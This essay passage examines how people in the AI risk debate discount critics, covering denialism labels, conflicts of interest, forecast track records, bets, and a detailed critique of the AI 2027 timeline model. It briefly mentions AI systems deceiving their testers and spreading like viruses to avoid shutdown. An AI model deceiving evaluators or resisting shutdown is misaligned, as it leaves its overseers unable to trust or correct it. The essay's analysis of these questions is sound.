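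As with "denialism" in general, someone has to decide that a doubt is unwarranted before applying this label. The doubt also has to contradict a consensus. Climate scientists have one, and it rests on measurements that outsiders can check. Yampolskiy's consensus is mainly that of "the AI Safety community", and people often join that community because they are already worried. He cites open letters with thousands of signatures, but these show agreement that safety deserves resources, which someone can believe while thinking extinction very unlikely. The estimates in the survey of 1,321 AI researchers varied far too widely to count as a consensus on the size of the risk.

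He also treats agreement among experts differently depending on whom it helps. When critics say that most AI researchers aren't worried, he disputes the claim, then says it wouldn't matter anyway, because 2 + 2 would not be 5 even if every mathematician thought so. He discounts critics who are not experts in AI safety, but says safety researchers don't need to write code to understand the danger. He could reply that coding and safety are different skills, but a psychologist who doubts his account of intelligence could make the same kind of reply.

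In other ways Yampolskiy is fairer than his label suggests. He reserves "pure denialism" for people who deny that existing AI systems pose any risk. He uses "scepticism" for doubts about future superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such systems. He describes the sceptics as "very smart, ethical human beings" and admits that he would benefit if his own field grew.

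He does answer about 35 objections, most of them in a few sentences. To the objection that we could always switch a dangerous AI off, he replies that computer viruses show why this may not be practical. That is a good short answer, but it works only for an AI that has spread as viruses do.

Yampolskiy calls several of Cegłowski's arguments "so weak they are not worth describing", says that their names hint at their quality, and refers readers to other people's replies. One of them, "Slavic Pessimism", is Cegłowski's argument about insecure webcams. Yampolskiy dismisses it by its title, although he begins his own paper with nearly the same point, that the poor security of today's software and internet-connected devices shows what to expect from future AI.

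In a longer survey also titled *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that every objection is a mistake. They also describe denialists as people who think that AI's benefits far outweigh any risks, but someone can believe that and still take the risks seriously, as surgeons do with operations.

The survey's answers to critics vary in quality. Some critics compare worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The survey rebuts this analogy by quoting a reply that people are already spending heavily on more capable AI, so a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Critics also say that a catastrophe depends on many uncertain steps all happening. The survey answers that AI is already harmful, but this doesn't tell us how likely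 those steps are.

### Looking for organised doubt

Tobacco companies paid to spread doubt about whether smoking was harmful. Anyone who accuses AI's defenders of the same thing needs evidence of such a campaign, beyond disagreement with scientists.

In 2018, Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, studied the use of scepticism about superintelligence as a political tool. His *October Newsletter* describes two papers, one on this tactic and one on remedies. In the second, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), he writes that tobacco companies pioneered the tactic in the 1950s and that fossil fuel and chemical companies copied it. He expected that AI could become profitable enough to tempt its makers to do the same, but reported "only hints of such behavior" so far.

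This is a sensible forecast based on a well-defined class, companies whose profitable products may be dangerous. But it gives no reason to think that a particular critic belongs to a campaign. A real campaign would leave evidence, such as payments to writers or internal memos that contradicted the public line. Yampolskiy and Baum present no such evidence about AI, and Yampolskiy's evidence is what tobacco and oil companies did.

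Baum also stretches the word "misinformation". He discusses a debate about whether a dangerous AI would deceive the people testing it or would reveal its faults before it was clever enough to hide them. Without taking a side, he says that only one answer can be right for any given system, so the other would qualify as misinformation. By this definition, an honest researcher who guesses wrong is spreading misinformation. The word is more useful for claims we already know to be false.

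### Discounting critics who profit from AI

Yampolskiy calls developers' conflict of interest "unquestionable". Their careers and stock options depend on building AI freely, so they will find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. This is a good reason to give little weight to an AI executive's assurance that there is nothing to fear.

Critics make the same charge in reverse when they dismiss warnings about AI as marketing. Safety researchers do have interests of their own. Yampolskiy suggests that they might raise money by developing safer products, and that a "Safe AI Inside" certificate could increase sales. He doesn't seem to have been writing for money, but a hostile reader could quote that suggestion much as he quotes the tobacco companies.

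Discounting only one side can have a large effect. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% estimate of the risk and hears one expert say that AI is dangerous and another say that it is safe. If she fully trusts an expert, his opinion multiplies or divides her odds by 9. If she thinks he has a stake in the answer, his opinion changes her odds by a factor of only 1.5.

| Whom she discounts for interest | Effect of the warning on her odds | Effect of the reassurance on her odds | Her final estimate |
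|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | × 9 | ÷ 9 | 10% |
| Only the expert who reassures | × 9 | ÷ 1.5 | 40% |
| Only the expert who warns | × 1.5 | ÷ 9 | 1.8% |
| Both | × 1.5 | ÷ 1.5 | 10% |

She has heard the same two opinions in every row, but her estimate ranges from 1.8% to 40% depending on whom she suspects. If she discounts both opinions, her estimate returns to its starting value and she has to look at the reasons behind them.

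An argument doesn't get weaker because the person making it is paid. Yann LeCun, for example, argued that engineers have no reason to build the human desire for power into machines. Yampolskiy replied without mentioning LeCun's employer, citing research suggesting that AI systems would seek power anyway because power helps them achieve other goals.

### Discounting critics who said AI would stall

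When critics repeatedly predict that AI is about to stop improving, we can count how many of their predictions came true. In 2026 the programmer Dan Luu checked the record of Ed Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic he had come across. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* begins with a talk from November 2024, in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology firms were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025, and was 30% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Google's parent company and Microsoft also kept growing.

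Luu examined Zitron's reasons as well as his results, since a forecaster can reason well and be unlucky. He found that Zitron had relied on an outside firm's estimate of Facebook's traffic when Meta's own figures indicated the opposite. Another writer found that a spreadsheet Zitron used to question Anthropic's revenue counted ten days in March twice.

These are good grounds for distrusting Zitron's next forecast about AI companies, but he may not be typical of sceptics. Luu quotes a suggestion that commentators win large audiences by taking extreme positions and leaving no room for doubt. If so, the best-known sceptics and enthusiasts will have worse records than their less famous peers. Luu compares Zitron to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose fans credit him with 86% accuracy, though Luu checked the same predictions and found 7%.

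Even the famous sceptics are not always wrong. Gary Marcus, a scientist who has written 474 posts on his blog since 2022, did better. Someone who posts as davegoldblatt took 2,218 testable claims from the blog and had Claude and ChatGPT check them against the evidence as of March 2026. They found that Marcus was right more often than wrong, and did best on specific technical criticisms. AI models may be poor judges of such claims, but any bias would probably not be in his favour, since he criticises the companies that make them.

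Optimists have made failed forecasts too. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve one of the famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Musk's forecast as mostly false and McLau's as false, although a single miss doesn't refute a 60% forecast.

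Bets can settle such disputes, but how much they reveal about each side's confidence depends on the odds. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, list ten difficult tasks. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. The bet is a good one for Marcus if he thinks there is more than a 9% chance that AI will fall short, while Brundage has to be at least 91% sure that it won't. So if Marcus loses, we will have learned little about how confident he was.

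Matthew Barnett and a colleague took a greater risk when they offered to bet at even odds that AI would progress slowly. They would win if no more than one of the events on their list, such as a model scoring above 80% in every subject of a broad knowledge test, happened before 2026. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?*, forecasters on a prediction market at one point gave them an 8% chance of winning.

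None of these bets is about whether AI will do terrible harm. If a critic wrongly predicted that AI progress would stall, how much he should revise his view of the danger depends on why he wasn't worried. Suppose he thought there was a 10% chance of very powerful AI in the coming decades, and a 5% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it came. If rapid progress raises his 10% to 90%, his estimate of the risk rises from 0.5% to 4.5%. Another critic was already 90% confident that powerful AI was coming, but gives it only a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe because she expects people to keep control of it. Rising test scores aren't evidence against that, so even if she becomes certain that powerful AI is coming, her estimate rises only from 0.45% to 0.5%.

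The same distinction limits what people who warn about AI can claim from their successful forecasts. Predicting rapid progress correctly shows good judgement about progress. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, graded its own forecasts for 2025 and estimated in February 2026 that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure its readers have since updated. At that pace, developments the scenario placed two years after its publication would take about three. That would make the scenario quite a good forecast of the technology, but little evidence about whether AI will kill anyone in 2030.

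Both sides would be easier to judge if more people wrote forecasts like those in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). *Hurtling through 2026* covers five kinds of task, including video games and mathematics. For each, it forecasts about an 80% chance that AI will do an easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance that it will do a harder one. If these probabilities are right, AI should do about five of the ten tasks. A sceptic could assign different probabilities to the same tasks, and nobody would have to argue about what counts as a stall.

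### Saying that critics haven't read the arguments

Some critics really are ignorant of what they criticise. Baum's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* quotes Steven Pinker as saying that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across many subjects. A survey had found 45 such projects, including one at Harvard, where Pinker works. Baum allows that Pinker may have been honest about what he knew, but the mistake still mattered because readers could have concluded that there was nothing to worry about.

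This charge is useful because it shows that a specific claim was false. It doesn't refute Pinker's other arguments, such as his later one that machines can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Similarly, Field's survey found that the least worried experts knew least about the standard arguments, but that doesn't show whether a particular expert's objection is sound.

"You haven't read the literature" becomes an evasion when the person saying it can't name a passage that answers the objection, since they can always recommend another book. Yampolskiy writes that it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced, which suggests that anyone still unconvinced is a poor reader or not very sharp. Yet the sceptics in the eight-week debate, most of them forecasters with excellent records, studied the arguments and hardly changed their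 views.

His list of the kinds of sceptic has the same problem. It includes non-experts, experts in the wrong field, professional sceptics, people who haven't read the literature, people who have read it but misunderstood it, and people with an interest or bias. Yampolskiy says elsewhere that healthy scepticism keeps researchers honest, and he credits early sceptics with restraining overoptimistic forecasts of AI. But his list has no category for someone who understood the best arguments and doubted a premise, so a reader who used it to sort critics would find none who deserved an answer.

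### A criticism that got an answer

The best example of a different approach is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). The physicist who writes as titotal was at first ready to reject *AI 2027* unread. He recalls that he was "happy to dismiss this work" and wait for its predictions to fail. When it kept spreading, he read the computer code behind its dates. His long review covers only the forecast of when AI would be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company.

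One version of that forecast used measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given rate of success. The forecast started at 15 minutes for an 80% success rate and assumed that this length would double in 4.5 months. In the version that titotal found most doubtful, each doubling then took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is therefore:

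months = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time never passes 45 months. By month 45, the task length would have doubled infinitely many times. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the length would double only ten times in that period, and AI would have reached tasks of 256 hours.

The 45-month limit doesn't depend on how good AI was at the start. As titotal pointed out, the curve would reach infinity on the same date even if it began with tasks lasting a nanosecond. The forecasters also treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the most important numbers in the model.

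Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked titotal's draft for factual errors and agreed to drop an argument that pointed the wrong way. The AI Futures Project's full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, followed in December 2025. It confirmed a bug in the code that had made Lifland's median date about nine months too early. After the team fixed the bug and made other corrections, some from another critic, Peter Johnson, and some of its own, that median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of reaching this level of coding by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The team paid both critics $500.

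The forecasters still defended the accelerating curve. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit on task length, so the curve must reach infinity if such an AI is possible. They also thought very long tasks share many skills, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should require fewer new skills than it might seem. titotal doubted this because AI systems learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones. Neither side could prove its case, but each now knew which assumption the other rejected.

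titotal and the forecasters also disagreed about what such a model is for. titotal thought people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. The forecasters replied that anyone deciding whether to go to law school is already guessing how soon AI will change the profession, and that a flawed model is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models* largely agreed with the forecasters but accepted many of titotal's points. Its author had switched off the accelerating curve when trying the code because it looked suspicious, but had not noticed how strange it was.

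The criticism affected the scenario less than one might expect. In *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Filan (2026) asked Lifland how far the numerical forecasts had determined the story. He answered that the forecasts of dates came late and mainly explained the team's reasoning, partly because moving the story to another year would have been a lot of work. So finding an error in the model did not remove the original reason for choosing 2027. But readers who had treated the model as independent evidence for that date had given the model too much weight.

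Readers could easily have filtered out titotal's work. He said he was "certainly no expert" on AI, wrote under a pseudonym, and put the word "bad" in his title. Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, objected to that word but praised the review as "real engagement". One person who had helped with *AI 2027* complained in comments on the analysis that nothing in the scenario was so crude. That may be true, but the bug would have been there whatever titotal called his post. We can't tell from one successful case how often outsiders find such errors, but offering a reward for finding them is a good way to learn.

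In a more general complaint on the EA Forum in 2026, a critic accused other members of repeating AI companies' announcements as fact, trusting test scores too readily and ignoring evidence of AI's limits. He gave a checkable example from the Mythos dispute, in which a 72% success rate at exploiting a web browser fell to 4.4% when two already fixed bugs were excluded. One commenter replied that the critic examined hopeful claims about AI progress more strictly than doubtful ones. The commenter added that people who had confidently announced fundamental limits before had not been right very often, though this didn't make the critic wrong, and asked what research would change his mind. The commenter used the track record reasonably, as a reason to be less confident in the claim but not to end the discussion.

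### Applying a filter to your own side

Anyone who uses one of these filters can state it without naming a side and then check whom it excludes. "Ignore people who earn money from their position" excludes executives who play down the risk, but also safety researchers and AI company employees who warn about it. "Ignore people whose forecasts failed" excludes Zitron and Musk, and may exclude *AI 2027*. "Ignore people who deny the consensus" excludes hardly anyone unless the person using it has already chosen whose agreement counts.

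"Ignore people who haven't read the best arguments against them" is a better filter. Both sides have members who would pass it, including titotal and the forecasters who answered him. But it doesn't help someone who wants a reason not to read the critics, because she would have to read them before she could use it against them. None of the four filters, stated this way, lets a person dismiss only her opponents.

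A filter for arguments can treat both sides alike and still be inaccurate. Tossing a coin to decide which arguments to read, for example, would be even-handed but wouldn't pick out the better ones. A good filter may also reject more arguments from one side, as a demand for measurements does with people who deny climate change. In the AI debate, a filter could exclude nearly every warning by requiring evidence of past catastrophes, or nearly every reassurance by requiring proof of safety.

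Yampolskiy makes the second demand. He wants developers to show that their AI is safe, though he admits that we can't even prove that a particular pit bull is safe with everyone. He also suggests considering a temporary moratorium on research into general AI. A critic who thinks such AI would cure diseases could ask him to first prove that the delay would harm nobody.
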